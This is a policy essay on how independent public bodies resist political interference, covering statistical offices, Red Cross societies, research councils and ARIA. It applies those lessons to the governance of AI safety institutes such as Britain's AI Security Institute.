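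On 1 August 2025 the bureau reported that employers had added only 73,000 jobs in July, and it cut its estimates for May and June by a combined 258,000. The bureau routinely makes such revisions as late survey replies arrive from employers. Within hours of the report, Trump dismissed the commissioner, Erika McEntarfer, and called the figures rigged. Bloom, Groshen and colleagues (2026), in *The Value of Reliable Statistics*, note that his administration has never presented evidence for this claim.

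They also estimated the economic cost of the dismissal. An index that counts newspaper articles about uncertain economic policy rose sharply from the week before the dismissal to the week after. Using earlier research on how uncertainty affects the economy, they converted that rise into about $20 billion of lost output, compared with the bureau's annual budget of $704 million.

This figure is rough and probably too high, because the bad jobs report and new tariffs on dozens of countries came in the same week and also generate articles about uncertainty. One of the four researchers, Erica Groshen, used to run the bureau. But even a tenth of the estimate would exceed the bureau's budget, and it suggests that attacks on statistics do have a cost, though it is spread too thinly for any president to feel.

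The dismissal was only part of what gave way. Mutikani (2026), in *Veteran economist, insider Matsumoto wins Senate approval as BLS commissioner*, describes an agency short of people and money:

- the administration had already disbanded the bureau's outside advisory boards
- more than a third of senior posts were vacant at the start of 2026
- the bureau collected fewer consumer prices and stopped publishing about 350 producer price indices
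- during a 43-day government shutdown in 2025 it could not collect data for October's unemployment rate, a gap without precedent in the series

Some of this predates Trump, since Congress had underfunded the bureau under both parties. That makes it hard for outsiders to tell when resources are being used as a political tool. An index may be missing because of a political choice or a budget problem, and even the remaining staff may not know which.

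The jobs figures remained sound. Hundreds of career staff compile them, and the commissioner normally sees them only once they are final, so a new commissioner can't easily change a number without many people knowing. Trump's first choice to replace McEntarfer was E.J. Antoni, a conservative critic of the bureau, but Trump withdrew the nomination after some Republicans objected. In August 2026 the Senate confirmed Brett Matsumoto, an economist who had worked at the bureau since 2015. On the same day the bureau published its largest downward revisions since those that led to McEntarfer's firing. In December it reported a loss of 6,000 jobs in November, when economists had expected a gain of 90,000, according to PBS News' *U.S. hiring stalls as employers cut 6,000 jobs in November* (2026).

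Outsiders have good reason to believe these numbers. Employers' unemployment insurance tax records cover over 95 per cent of jobs, and the bureau checks its monthly survey against them every year. A private payroll company, ADP, also publishes a monthly estimate, so a doctored figure would drift away from both the tax records and ADP's estimate.

Matsumoto promised senators that career staff would approve any change in method and that the bureau would announce it beforehand. The promise is personal, so the next commissioner does not have to keep it. Groshen worries more about a plan to remove job protections from about 50,000 federal employees. She fears the plan will cover the people who compile the statistics.

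The comparison with Greece partly supports Carpenter's view that reputation and allies matter more than statutes. The BLS, founded in 1884, survived with weak legal protection for its head, while ELSTAT's president was covered by a modern law and still spent years as a defendant. But INDEC was nearly forty years old when it collapsed, and Statistics Canada, despite having many allies and one of the best reputations in the world, did not prevail until the government changed.

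### Failures that leave no trace

These four cases are famous because the conflict became public. Bevacqua, Georgiou, Sheikh and McEntarfer all lost a job, resigned or went on trial. An office whose chief quietly dropped an awkward table would look like a success. The cases can therefore show how interference happens and which defences failed, but not how often governments try to interfere or how often a given protection stops them.

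These cases are also biased toward failures that outsiders could detect. They can easily check a price index because prices are on display. They couldn't check a count of homeless people or hospital infections in the same way, so doctored figures there are probably under-represented.

Some researchers have looked for interference without relying on known scandals. Luis Martínez (2022) compared countries' reported economic growth with satellite measurements of their lights at night. For the same increase in light, autocracies reported more growth than democracies, and he estimated that autocracies overstate their yearly growth by about 35 per cent. Differences in what countries produce might explain part of that gap, though he tested for several of them. If his estimate is roughly right, doctored figures are far more common than the well-known scandals suggest.

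### From price indices to test results

A body that tests AI models could easily adopt a release calendar. Developers don't launch models monthly, so each report would have to be due a set time after launch, say thirty days. If a security concern prevented publication, the institute could still announce on the due date that a report exists and has been withheld. With such a calendar, outsiders would have learned of the June 2026 halt in CAISI's reports from the first missed date, without a leak.

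Release calendars can also fail for mundane reasons. According to *BLS took steps to fix data release failures* (Revell, 2026), the Labor Department's inspector general found that the BLS had released inflation and jobs data at the wrong times in 2024. That August, some banks got revised job figures by phoning the bureau before the figures were public. A testing body whose results could move markets would also need to control who receives them and when.

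AI safety institutes need a wider rule on early access than statistical offices do, because both the minister and the developer usually see the findings before publication. Early access for the developer is useful because the firm can correct mistakes and fix dangerous faults. Giving both a fixed number of days, and publishing a list of who saw the draft, would limit their opportunity to press for changes.

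Publishing methods is harder because developers can train their models on any test questions an institute releases, and some questions about weapons are dangerous in themselves. Statistical offices similarly keep secret the names of the shops they visit to collect prices, but they publish the weights and formulas behind their price indexes. An institute could likewise disclose how many questions it asked, how it scored them and which version of the model it tested. Readers could then spot a change of method between two reports, though they couldn't redo the test.

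Cavallo exposed Argentina's false inflation figures by recalculating inflation from prices on a supermarket's website, but this kind of independent check mostly fails for AI safety institutes. Before a model's release, only the developer and the people it chooses can run it, so an outside laboratory has nothing to check an institute's report against. After release, outsiders can run their own tests, but the public version may have different safeguards from the one the institute tested, so a difference between the two results would prove little. Repeat checks like those in Gujarat, carried out by an institute in another country, could partly make up for this.

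Georgiou's conviction also shows why an institute's founding law should name the person who decides on releases. The European code did, but the Greek statute named only the organisation, and an appeal court used the difference to convict him.

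## Case histories: Red Cross and Red Crescent societies as auxiliaries

The Greek statistician Andreas Georgiou got some of his most effective support from abroad, from Eurostat and the European Court of Human Rights. Red Cross and Red Crescent societies have answered to an organisation abroad since the nineteenth century. They particularly need one because their legal position requires them to help their governments but sometimes to refuse.

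### Helping the army and staying separate from it

*The legal status of National Red Cross and Red Crescent Societies* (Lanord, 2000) traces the auxiliary role to an 1863 conference in Geneva, which resolved that each country should have a committee to help the army's medical services in wartime. The founders did not expect generals to let private volunteers onto a battlefield uninvited, so they let each government accept or refuse the help. Florence Nightingale worried that if the societies became too strong, states would stop looking after their own wounded.

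The First Geneva Convention of 1949 keeps the same arrangement. A society's medical staff get the protection that army medics have if they do only medical work and obey military laws and regulations, and if their government has recognised and authorised the society.

The societies belong to the International Red Cross and Red Crescent Movement, together with two organisations in Geneva, the International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC), which works mainly in wars, and the International Federation of Red Cross and Red Crescent Societies (IFRC, or the Federation), which is the societies' own membership body. The Movement's Statutes (International Red Cross and Red Crescent Movement, 1986) set ten conditions that a society must meet. The third is that its government recognises it as a voluntary aid society, auxiliary to the public authorities. The fourth is that it has an autonomous status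 that lets it follow the Movement's seven principles, which include impartiality, neutrality and independence. Together, these two conditions distinguish a society from both an ordinary charity and a branch of the health ministry.

Governments helped write these rules. The Movement's International Conference adopted the Statutes, and states that have joined the Geneva Conventions vote there on equal terms with the societies. In Article 2, the states promise to respect the societies' adherence to the principles at all times. The same article provides that the Statutes do not affect state sovereignty, so a government that breaks this promise faces few consequences under them.

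### A duty to say no

The 2007 conference described the relationship more exactly. In the International Conference of the Red Cross and Red Crescent's *Specific nature of the International Red Cross and Red Crescent Movement* (2007), usually known as Resolution 2, the government and the society agree on where the society will supplement or replace public services. The resolution then deals with requests:

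- The society must seriously consider any request from the authorities that falls within its mandate.
- The government must not ask for anything that conflicts with the principles.
- If it does, the society has a duty to decline, and the government should respect the refusal.

If a ministry asks a society to run shelters after a flood, the society has to consider the request seriously. But if the ministry requires the shelters to turn away foreigners, the society has to refuse, because impartiality rules out discrimination by nationality.

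Having a duty to refuse, and not just a right, helps the society's leaders answer an angry minister. They can say that they had no choice and that the minister's own government agreed to the rule. If they had only a right, the minister could ask why they chose to use it.

Resolutions of the conference are not legally binding as such. They matter more once a parliament puts them into national law, and the International Red Cross and Red Crescent Movement's *Revised Model Law* (2026), a draft for consultation, offers clauses for doing so. It would replace a 1999 model that had no clauses on requests and refusals. If officials want to reword the seven principles, the draft advises the society to replace the full text in the bill with a reference to it, so that no country ends up with its own version of neutrality.

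The draft is weaker on money. According to the explanatory notes, the government's duty of respect rules out financial, contractual or administrative conditions that could compromise the principles. The clause itself requires only that the authorities respect the society's decisions. A government could therefore pass the model clause word for word and still attach such conditions to its grants. The draft also refers to a 2005 Movement policy that limits what societies may accept from companies.

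Unlike a statistical office, a Red Cross society protects its independence partly by keeping quiet, because neutrality forbids it to take part in political controversies. Its independence is therefore easiest to see when it refuses a request or treats someone the government would rather it ignored. An AI safety institute could not do its main job if it kept equally quiet.

### How a society gets in

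A new society needs recognition from the ICRC, which chooses its own members from among Swiss citizens, with no government appointing them. Existing societies have no vote on recognition. Once recognised, the society can apply to join the Federation, which admits societies by consensus or, failing that, by 60 per cent of the votes.

Lanord, who worked as a legal officer at the Federation from 1992 to 1999, considers the ICRC's check limited. The ICRC examines mostly legal documents, which are easier to judge than a society's conduct. It has also been flexible. It recognised Iceland's society in 1925, when by Lanord's account Iceland was not yet independent, but refused one in Trieste in 1947 because relations between East and West made the decision too sensitive.

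The ICRC has its own interests at stake when it decides whether to recognize a national society, because it needs governments to let its staff into prisons and war zones, and its decision can anger them. Just after the Second World War, it discussed internally whether to give up this role. A guardian like the ICRC can be beyond the control of any one government and still depend on the goodwill of governments in general.

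### Reviewing the rules

The ICRC and the Federation also run a joint commission that reviews the societies' statutes and the national laws that recognise them. The IFRC's *Guidance for National Society Statutes 2018* (2018) sets out what the statutes must and could contain. Societies have to consult the commission and take its advice into account, but the commission cannot approve or reject a text.

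Progress has been slow. According to the Joint Statutes Commission's *Movement Approach to Strengthen the National Society Statutory and Constitutional Base* (2024), 24 of 191 societies had statutes that met every minimum standard by the middle of 2024, up from 20 of 192 two years earlier. The societies had promised to finish their reviews by the end of 2024, but 53 still had to conduct one.

Of the 105 societies that had been in touch with the commission, only 57 had statutes fully in line with the seven principles, and only 38 met the standard on the legitimacy and capacity of governing bodies. That standard covers the rules for electing or appointing leaders, which a government would look to first if it wanted its own people in charge.

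The guidance makes at least one modest, optional suggestion about government influence inside a society. To protect its independence, a society could decide that patrons and honorary members do not automatically take part in decisions.

These figures describe documents, so they can't show how many societies do what their ministers tell them. Some societies postponed the work because of wars or the pandemic, and a few finished it but never sent the commission the final text. A society with outdated statutes may still be independent, just as BaFin appears freer in practice than in law.

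National law also takes precedence over the guidance. If the two conflict, the society is supposed to open a dialogue with the authorities and try to change the law. Some societies need official approval before they can amend certain parts of their statutes. Where a government decree contains the statutes, Lanord sees almost no chance that anyone will act on Geneva's comments. Under the new model law, societies are asked to show the commission a draft before the government receives it, so that the commission can comment earlier.

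### Suspension

Under the IFRC's *Constitution* (2024), the Governing Board can punish a member society by issuing a warning, making a breach public, ending the Federation's support, restricting voting rights or suspending the society. It can suspend a society for breaking any of the principles, whether the society does so "on its own initiative or under pressure from the government".

Suspension, though it seems harsh, shows outsiders that the other members don't accept a society's conduct. This matters to them because all the societies use the same few emblems, and a fighter at a checkpoint who has seen one society serve a government may not trust the next.

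For a long time, the threat of suspension was hardly credible. In 2000, Lanord wrote that the societies had never suspended one of their peers, although the rules had existed since 1932. At that time, suspension required a 60 per cent vote of the General Assembly, though the board could suspend a society provisionally, and there was no procedure for expulsion. He concluded that suspension was too unwieldy to deter anyone.

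The societies had reason to keep discipline weak, since any member that voted for strict rules might later face them. They also cited their independence in resisting a system of regular reporting on their integrity. In Lanord's view, they often misread that independence as independence from the ICRC and the Federation. A body can therefore invoke its independence to resist the organisations that protect it, as well as the state that sponsors it.

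The present rules are easier to use. The board itself can suspend a society after examining a panel's recommendation, and the suspension stands unless the General Assembly overturns it on appeal. As a last resort, the assembly can expel a society by a majority of 60 per cent of the votes.

The current constitution also allows action against individuals. If a committee recommends that a society's leader step aside and the leader stays, the Federation's president and vice-presidents can order the leader to go. The society itself faces sanctions only if the leader ignores that order. This is fairer because the society can keep its standing by parting with its leader.

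The Federation suspended the Belarus Red Cross in 2023, not long after the society had been working with Geneva on its rules. The Joint Statutes Commission's *Movement Approach to Strengthening National Society Statutory and Constitutional Base* (2022) lists it among the societies that had requested and held an online meeting about their statutes. The meeting didn't prevent a crisis, but it would be unfair to expect a review of documents to do so.

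The same list includes the Russian Red Cross, which also consulted the commission about the law that recognises it. The commission's account covers the period up to 1 March 2022, five days after Russia began its full-scale invasion of Ukraine. Advice on a law is not evidence of how a society behaves once its country is at war, when the pressure on it is greatest.

A suspended society immediately loses its membership rights, including its vote, and any of its people who hold office in the Federation must give it up. But it keeps its ICRC recognition and its position under national law. The government that caused the trouble loses nothing directly. By contrast, when the IMF censured Argentina over false inflation figures, the censure fell on the state itself, because the state was the member.

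A government that wants an obedient society may not mind much if the Federation suspends it. The society loses foreign colleagues who might have supported its staff against the ministry, and it becomes more dependent on the ministry. The Federation's constitution gives it the job of both guarding the societies' integrity and protecting their interests, and these duties conflict when a society has given in to its government.

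### Recognition that nobody has withdrawn

The Statutes give the ICRC the power to recognise a society, which the society needs to join the Federation, but do not mention withdrawing recognition. This may make recognition a weaker means of pressure than it appears. A 1973 resolution provides only that a society whose statutes no longer meet the conditions would "lay itself open to question". When Lanord wrote in 2000, the ICRC had never withdrawn a society's recognition.

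The ICRC did not withdraw recognition from the German Red Cross as a sanction during the Nazi years, so the recognition system gave the society no protection and the regime no reason to hold back. The ICRC did not tell the other societies that the old German society was gone until new ones had formed, in West Germany in 1952 and in East Germany in 1954.

The main response was to change the rules after the Second World War. Governments had damaged the independence of many societies, and in 1948 the International Conference adopted the conditions for recognizing societies, which until then had been the ICRC's own text. The Fourth Geneva Convention of 1949 added an article to protect societies in occupied countries. Lanord traces that article to the First World War, when the Belgian Red Cross nearly lost its autonomy.

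In other cases, the ICRC could not withdraw recognition from a society without taking sides. Lanord's examples, which he dates to the 1930s, are the societies of Ethiopia, Danzig and the Baltic states. Announcing that a country's Red Cross no longer exists can look like agreeing that the country no longer exists. The only clear announcement of a society's end concerned the Soviet alliance of Red Cross and Red Crescent societies, which had dissolved itself.

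Lanord himself acknowledges the case for this restraint. He says dialogue is better than ostracism, and points out that a society without recognition could go on using its name and emblem at home. He still finds it illogical that no procedure exists for a society that continually flouts every condition, and he thinks the threat alone would have some deterrent effect. The German case supports his argument for a procedure, but it can't show whether the threat would deter, because nobody knows whether a threat from Geneva would have influenced that government.

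### Access, and what it costs

Defenders of the auxiliary role argue that it gets help to people whom outsiders can't reach. The IFRC's *The Specific Nature of the Red Cross and Red Crescent Movement* (2007) presents the role as one thing that sets the societies apart from other charities and the United Nations. A recognised society can usually expect its own law and often tax exemption, and under the model law officials would invite it to relief coordination meetings. In war, its medical staff have a protected status that the Geneva Conventions also offer to other relief societies, though hardly any of those have taken it up.

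Critics reply that this access comes from one side. Lanord doubts that the 1949 system always lets a society stay independent, or in some cases even neutral and impartial, because its protected staff come under military law. He describes First World War societies that joined in the war effort more than they needed to and got caught up in nationalism. They did so without being forced, because their leaders shared the country's feelings, and laws that protect a society from ministers do little to prevent that.

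The two sides disagree partly because they have different kinds of war in mind. The wartime status was designed for conflicts between states, in which each army brings its own medics and respects the other's. Most conflicts now take place inside one country, where the government is one of the fighting parties, so its recognition can count against a society. Agreements made in 1977 widened the protection, but rebel commanders may not accept it.

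The value of the auxiliary role depends on whether people on the other side can tell the society apart from the state. Under Resolution 2, staff lent to the army's medical services are subject to military law, but the same paragraph requires the society to stay "clearly distinguishable from military and other governmental bodies". A society can meet both conditions, but doing so is hard if its staff work inside a military hospital.

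Defenders of the auxiliary role have the better argument after a flood or an epidemic, when there is no fighting, the state has the trucks and warehouses, and a society on good terms with officials can reach people sooner. Critics have the stronger argument in a civil war, because a society that was close to the ministry in peacetime can't easily become neutral when fighting starts.

### A guardian for AI safety institutes?

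The international network of AI safety institutes works most like the joint commission on statutes, but it gives advice on test methods rather than on its members' independence from their governments. Publishing advice gives the network no power over a government that silences its institute.

The members of such a network would have to agree on a condition like the Movement's fourth, which requires autonomous status, before the network could protect their independence. The British and American institutes are both inside government and would not meet that condition. A rule strict enough to protect independence would therefore exclude the institutes with the longest experience of testing.

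Choosing the judges would be just as difficult. If the institutes' directors voted on each other, every voter would answer to a minister, and a vote to censure the American institute would amount to one government criticising another. The ICRC avoids this problem by choosing its own members, but it has still been reluctant to use its position.

Suspension would also be a poor sanction, because it would cut a member off from the institutes abroad that could repeat its tests, just when its government was interfering. Two other tools from the Red Cross would harm the member less. One is to make a breach public, for example by announcing that a member finished a report and its government blocked it. The other is the duty to decline. If governments agreed that an institute's head must refuse a minister's request to change a finding, a director under pressure could point to a rule that the minister's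 own government had signed.

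## Case histories: research councils and who picks the projects

Red Cross societies and their governments agree in advance which requests a society must refuse. Research councils have a similar agreement with their sponsors, under which ministers set the total budget and scientists choose who gets the money.

In a typical council, researchers send in proposals, outside specialists comment on them, and a panel of scientists ranks them. The council then funds proposals from the top of the list until the money runs out. Suppose 100 teams apply and there is money for 20. A minister who can veto individual projects can strike out number 7 because he dislikes its title. If he controls only the budget, he can cut it by a tenth, but that removes numbers 19 and 20, whatever they are about. He can still do a lot of damage to science this way, but he will find it hard to punish a particular scientist.

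### A principle with a doubtful pedigree

In Britain this division of labour is called the Haldane principle, after Richard Haldane, the politician whose committee reported on the machinery of government in 1918, but his report doesn't contain the principle. Wakeham (2009), in *The Haldane Principle*, points out that Haldane wanted departments to commission research for their own policies and a ministry to take charge of general research. The report did not recommend arm's-length bodies, and it left three politicians on the committee that funded medical research at the time.

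The historian David Edgerton traces the Haldane principle to the early 1960s in *The 'Haldane Principle' and other invented traditions in science policy*. In 1962 the head of the government's industrial research department published a full account of its work without mentioning the principle. Two years later Lord Hailsham, a Conservative who had recently been in charge of the research councils, used it to attack Labour's new Ministry of Technology. Edgerton notes that the principle tends to reappear when the councils are challenged, as in 1972, when the government moved about a quarter of their money to departments.

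An invented tradition can still restrain people. A review of British physics chaired by Wakeham looked for ministerial interference in the choice of projects and found none. It did find a grey area, since in the budget round before the review ministers had apparently required councils to join particular programmes or work with particular partners as a condition of funding.

In a statement to Parliament, David Willetts, then the science minister, tried to separate ministers' decisions from those of the research councils (Willetts 2010). Ministers would set the total budget, divide it between the councils and approve large facilities. They would not choose projects or researchers, or decide how a council split its own share. They could ask councils to work on national priorities such as energy or ageing, provided the councils chose the projects.

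These lines left ministers plenty of room to influence research. A year earlier, a House of Commons committee had concluded that the "savings" the government demanded from the councils were really an attempt to steer research, according to UK Parliament's *Committee publish report on science and engineering policy* (2009). In 2013, Willetts argued that the principle did not apply to about £1.5 billion of spending on buildings and equipment, Times Higher Education reported in *Outside the ring-fence, beyond Haldane, the big bucks should stop* (2013).

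### What section 103 does and does not forbid

Parliament put the Haldane principle into law in the *Higher Education and Research Act 2017*, which created UK Research and Innovation (UKRI), the body that now contains the research councils. Mark Walport, UKRI's first chief executive, conceded in *Delivering the lessons of Haldane* (2018) that Haldane's report did not contain the principle named after him.

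Section 103 protects the councils less than its reputation suggests. When making a grant to UKRI, attaching conditions or giving a direction, the minister must "have regard to" the principle, which means considering it but not necessarily following it. A minister who never considered it might lose in court, but one who considered it and departed from it for good reasons probably would not.

The definition is also looser than Willetts's. He wrote that researchers themselves should decide on individual proposals. Under section 103, these decisions are "best taken following an evaluation" of the proposals' quality and likely impact, for example by peer review, but the section doesn't specify who decides after the evaluation. A minister could read the reviewers' scores, pick a lower-ranked project, and still claim to have respected the wording.

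The act does contain a real prohibition, but it covers only Research England, the part of UKRI that gives universities general funding for research.

| What a minister might do | Project grants from the councils | Research England's funding |
|---|---|---|
| Set the total | Allowed | Allowed |
| Direct UKRI how to spend the money | Allowed, after considering the principle | Only through requirements that cover every institution, or every one of a given kind |
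| Tie the money to a particular research programme | Not forbidden | Forbidden |

UKRI must obey any direction. The minister must publish the size of each grant and any share reserved for one council, but these sections don't similarly require the minister to publish a direction. Much therefore depends on ministers choosing not to use their powers. This is common in Commonwealth countries, as Hanretty and Koop observed of regulators.

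### Australia: eleven vetoes, then six

Australian law gave ministers much more direct control over grants. The Australian Research Council (ARC), which funds research outside medicine, only recommended grants, and the minister approved them. In practice, ministers there also usually accepted the whole list.

In 2017 and 2018 Australia's education minister, Simon Birmingham, rejected eleven recommended humanities projects worth about A$4.2 million. The public found out only in October 2018, through questions at a Senate hearing. Birmingham then defended his decision by suggesting that taxpayers would not want to pay for a study of art around the Strait of Gibraltar. On Christmas Eve 2021 one of his successors, Stuart Robert, rejected six more projects, including two on modern China and one on school pupils who campaign on climate change. He said all six were poor value for money and did not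 serve the national interest.

The six projects Robert vetoed were only about one in a hundred of those the council had recommended in that round. But the number of vetoes is a poor measure of their effect, because a historian of China who reads about them may propose a safer project next time, and there is no way to count the proposals that researchers decided not to write.

A new Labor government commissioned three academics to lead a review of the council. Their report, the Australian Department of Education's *Trusting Australia's Ability* (2023), found that ministers had intervened at least five times in about twenty years and that this had "dramatically eroded" trust. According to Johnson's *Ministers should get out of the way of research grants* (2023), at least four ministers from the conservative Coalition had used the veto. The reviewers proposed that ministers keep the veto only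 for national security.

Parliament changed the law in March 2024, over the Coalition's opposition, and the change took effect that July. A board now approves most grants. InnovationAus' *Govt research vetoes stamped out* lists what the minister kept:

- approval of the council's funding guidelines
- approval of grants in some designated programmes, such as the large Centres of Excellence
- a veto on grounds of security, defence or international relations

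The minister also announced the board's first members, so appointments remain a way to influence it. Greens senators wanted to abolish the security veto as well, but it stayed.

Jason Clare, the minister who steered the reform through Parliament, has already used this power to refuse thirteen applications on security grounds, according to Future Campus' *Clare Vetoes 13 ARC Grants*. That is more than Birmingham rejected, but the comparison may mislead. The council did not reveal whether any of the thirteen had passed its own assessment, so it is unclear how often, if ever, Clare overruled the experts.

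The reform clearly made ministerial refusals more open. Clare had to tell Parliament about his, while Birmingham's vetoes stayed hidden until a senator asked about them. But Parliament learned only how many applications Clare had refused and the broad legal ground. Without seeing the specific reasons, outsiders can't judge a security refusal the way they can judge a minister's opinion of art history.

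Labor has governed since the new law passed, so the law has not yet been tested under the Coalition, which used the old veto most freely and voted against giving it up. If a Coalition minister leaves the board alone, that will be much better evidence that the law works.

### The United States: cancelling grants after the experts have chosen

The American system has a weakness that the Australian reform did not have to address. Congress requires the National Institutes of Health (NIH), the main public funder of medical research, to put proposals through scientific review. But a federal regulation lets agencies end a grant that no longer fits their priorities. In 2025 the Trump administration changed the priorities and used that regulation to cancel grants that reviewers had approved.

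The NIH began cancelling grants in February 2025, starting with subjects such as diversity, transgender health and vaccine hesitancy. By June, employees who signed a public protest letter counted about 2,100 cancelled grants worth around $9.5 billion, part of which researchers had already spent. The National Science Foundation (NSF), which funds most other fields, started in April and cancelled more than 1,500 grants worth over $1 billion.

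Researchers and states sued, and in June 2025 William Young, a federal judge in Boston, ruled that the NIH cancellations before him were illegal and ordered the agency to restore the grants. Two months later the Supreme Court, by five votes to four, let the agency stop paying about $783 million while the case continued. The majority thought that people who want grant money back probably have to sue in the Court of Federal Claims, which hears contract disputes with the government. A different five-justice majority left in place Young's ruling against the internal directives behind the cancellations.

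In December 2025 the NIH agreed in a settlement to reconsider applications it had shelved under those directives. Scientists at the University of California did better, because a judge in San Francisco ordered the NSF and other agencies to restore their grants and an appeals court refused to suspend the order.

Opponents of a cut to NIH overhead payments won a much clearer court victory. In February 2025 the agency announced that it would pay universities a flat 15 per cent on top of each grant for overheads such as laboratories and electricity, about half the usual rate. Congress had specifically banned changes to how the agency pays these costs in its annual budgets. Judges blocked the cut, and an appeals court upheld their decision in January 2026. Among central banks, too, a precise ban on lending to the government protected independence more than general guarantees did.

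The administration also changed who decides on grants. The NSF's director, Sethuraman Panchanathan, resigned in April 2025, more than a year before his six-year term ended. In August President Trump ordered agencies to have political appointees review new grants and to treat scientific reviewers' recommendations only as advice. In April 2026 the White House dismissed the members of the National Science Board, the outside experts who oversee the NSF.

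### One project or a whole budget

The president asked Congress to cut the NSF's budget by more than half in fiscal year 2026 and the NIH's by about 40 per cent. Congress instead cut the NSF's by about 3 per cent and slightly increased the NIH's. American scientists therefore kept their budget but lost control of many individual grants. Britain is nearly the reverse, because a minister can shrink a council's budget at any time but will cause a scandal by picking a project.

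Rules about individual grant decisions guard against the kind of interference that is politically easiest for a minister. A veto hurts one team, which may never learn why it lost, and Birmingham's eleven vetoes went unnoticed for months. Cutting the budget is harder because it hurts hundreds of teams at once and their universities will complain together, but the rules don't stop a minister who is willing to face those complaints.

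They also work well only because a council makes hundreds or thousands of decisions a year. They could protect the research grants that Britain's AI Security Institute awards to outside scientists. They would do less for its testing, because it examines models from only a handful of companies and one awkward result would stand out. If a minister closed the team that tests whether models can help with biological weapons, that would stop an unwelcome finding on the subject almost as precisely as a veto of the report. Freedom to publish each finding therefore protects an institute much less if its budget has no security.

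### ARIA: a chair with two employers

Ministers set up Britain's Advanced Research and Invention Agency (ARIA) to operate at a distance from them. It funds high-risk science, including research on AI safety, and its own programme directors choose the projects. The 2022 act that created it prevents ministers from abolishing it for ten years, but in 2026 it faced trouble from industry.

On 2 September 2026 ARIA's chair, Matt Clifford, announced that he was joining Anthropic to lead its dealings with governments outside North America. He had written the government's AI strategy and helped set up the taskforce that became the AI Security Institute. He planned to keep the ARIA post. ARIA was an Anthropic customer under a commercial licence, according to The Next Web's *Matt Clifford quits as ARIA chair over his Anthropic job*.

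Two days later Chi Onwurah, who chairs the House of Commons Science, Innovation and Technology Committee, wrote to the AI minister. In her letter, which the committee published as *AI safety and ARIA governance* (2026), she called the arrangement "a clear conflict of interest". She asked what assessment officials had made, and whether any conflict would ever be too serious to manage by having the chair step out of the relevant decisions.

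Clifford decided to resign on 6 September. He said he did not want his new job to distract from ARIA's work, but the Guardian reported that pressure from senior MPs had forced him out. The next day Liam Byrne, chair of the House of Commons Business and Trade Committee, asked the government to publish its assessments (*Resignation of Matt Clifford as Chair of ARIA*, 2026).

The science minister, Chris McDonald (2026), replied to Onwurah on 18 September that officials had known of Clifford's plans since 31 July and had assessed the conflict under the code of conduct for board members of public bodies. In August they agreed that Clifford would step out of decisions that could benefit Anthropic and would not use ARIA's information to the company's advantage. McDonald let him stay on stricter terms until 6 November while the department looked for a successor. Clifford also had to avoid decisions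 that could help Anthropic indirectly by influencing the wider AI sector. During that time, ARIA could not agree any partnership with Anthropic and had to report to the department every fortnight.

Nobody has accused Clifford of doing anything improper, so the case is about the rules. It differs from the revolving door at the American patent office, where examiners favoured firms that might hire them later, because Clifford would have held both jobs at once. Recusal works for a decision specifically about Anthropic, such as renewing the licence, but it works badly for the broader choices a chair is there to make. If ARIA considered a large programme on cheaper AI chips or on independent safety tests, every leading developer would have a stake in the result. A chair who sat out all such discussions would miss much of the agency's business.

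ARIA's independence from ministers did not protect it here, and its sponsor had approved the arrangement. Officials had five weeks to object in private but accepted safeguards instead. Clifford resigned two days after Onwurah's letter, although her committee has no power to remove anyone. Publicity seems to have led to the resignation, and the matter became public only because an appointment like this is hard to keep secret.

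McDonald promised to review how his department handles conflicts of interest. He did not answer Onwurah's question about which conflicts would be too serious for recusal to resolve. His department is also responsible for business and trade, so the officials who judge the next case will again work for a ministry that wants companies like Anthropic to invest in Britain.

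## The British institute's record, 2023 to 2026

Unlike the Advanced Research and Invention Agency, Britain's AI Security Institute (AISI) has no act of Parliament of its own, so ministers could close it with an announcement. Its official page, *AI Security Institute*, describes it as part of the Cabinet Office, the ministry that supports the prime minister, so it has no legal existence apart from the ministers it advises.

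| Feature | AISI's position in December 2026 |
|---|---|
| Legal basis | None of its own |
| Appointment and removal | In ministers' hands, with no fixed term in law |
| Money | Ministers set the amount |
| Staff | Government employees, some of them from AI developers |
| Access to information | By agreement with each developer |
| Control of publication | Frequent reports, but no fixed dates and no public rule on who decides |
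| Outside guardian | None, though parliamentary committees ask questions |

Money is the institute's strongest point of the seven. The government has backed it with £360 million, according to News Times' *Inside the British lab hunting for dangers lurking in AI* (2026), while the American centre was due to receive about $10 million in 2026. The British figure must cover several years, because the institute's annual budget was about £66 million in 2025, when it had more than 100 technical staff. A budget of that size lets it write its own tests and hire people whom the developers also want. But it doesn't protect the institute from ministers, because they can change the amount.

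Early in 2024 a House of Lords committee called for stronger governance in the science ministry and at regulators to reduce the risk of "inadvertent regulatory capture and groupthink", according to IBTimes UK's *House of Lords Report Urges UK Government to Reevaluate AI Safety Focus*. The committee also thought the debate on AI safety had focused too much on catastrophic risks. If testers and developers trained at the same few companies, they may agree too readily about which dangers to test for.

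AISI publishes often. It released its findings on Mythos, an Anthropic model with unusual hacking skills, six days after Anthropic announced the model in April 2026. In June 2026 it made public parts of its testing software and a benchmark that measures whether chatbots disclose that they are AI when users ask.

But the institute has no release calendar. The minister Kanishka Narayan (2025) said in *Artificial Intelligence*, a written answer to Parliament, that the institute had tested more than 30 models by October 2025. Its first published results, in May 2024, covered five models and labelled them by colour instead of naming them. Developers may submit models more readily when results are anonymous, as the access arithmetic suggests. In a later answer with the same title, Narayan (2026) said the tests had found many flaws, which developers can fix before release.

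### A new name and a new ministry

Peter Kyle (2025), then the science secretary, told a Commons committee by letter that he had announced the institute's change of name, from "Safety" to "Security", at the Munich Security Conference on 14 February 2025. In *AI Security Institute*, a statement to Parliament ten days later, Kyle (2025) presented the new name as a better description of what the team had always done. He said its work did not centre on freedom of speech or on deciding what counts as bias and discrimination.

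The institute's 2023 founding paper listed bias among the harms it would study, so the remit narrowed, although Kyle described it as unchanged. The institute would also gain a new team to study criminal misuse with the Home Office, and its staff would work with the defence ministry's science laboratory and the National Cyber Security Centre.

Kyle did not mention American politics, but the timing raises the question of whether they influenced his announcement in Munich. President Trump had returned to office the month before, and his administration was hostile to work on bias. Three days before the announcement, Britain and the United States had both declined to sign the declaration of an AI summit in Paris. On the day of the Munich announcement, the British government also announced an agreement with Anthropic on using AI in public services.

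The effect on research seems modest. AISI files its June 2026 chatbot benchmark under "Human Influence", so it still studies some social harms. The episode is more useful as evidence of how easily a minister can redirect the institute. Kyle didn't have to win a vote, and outsiders can't tell whether the directors agreed with him.

In November 2024 Kyle said he would make the developers' voluntary commitments legally binding and turn the institute into an arm's-length body. The government was then drafting a bill on the public-safety risks of frontier AI, according to the Tony Blair Institute's *Getting the UK's Legislative Strategy for AI Right*. The bill never reached Parliament. In 2026 the Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee's *Guardrails for growth* found that Britain still had no legislative framework for frontier AI.

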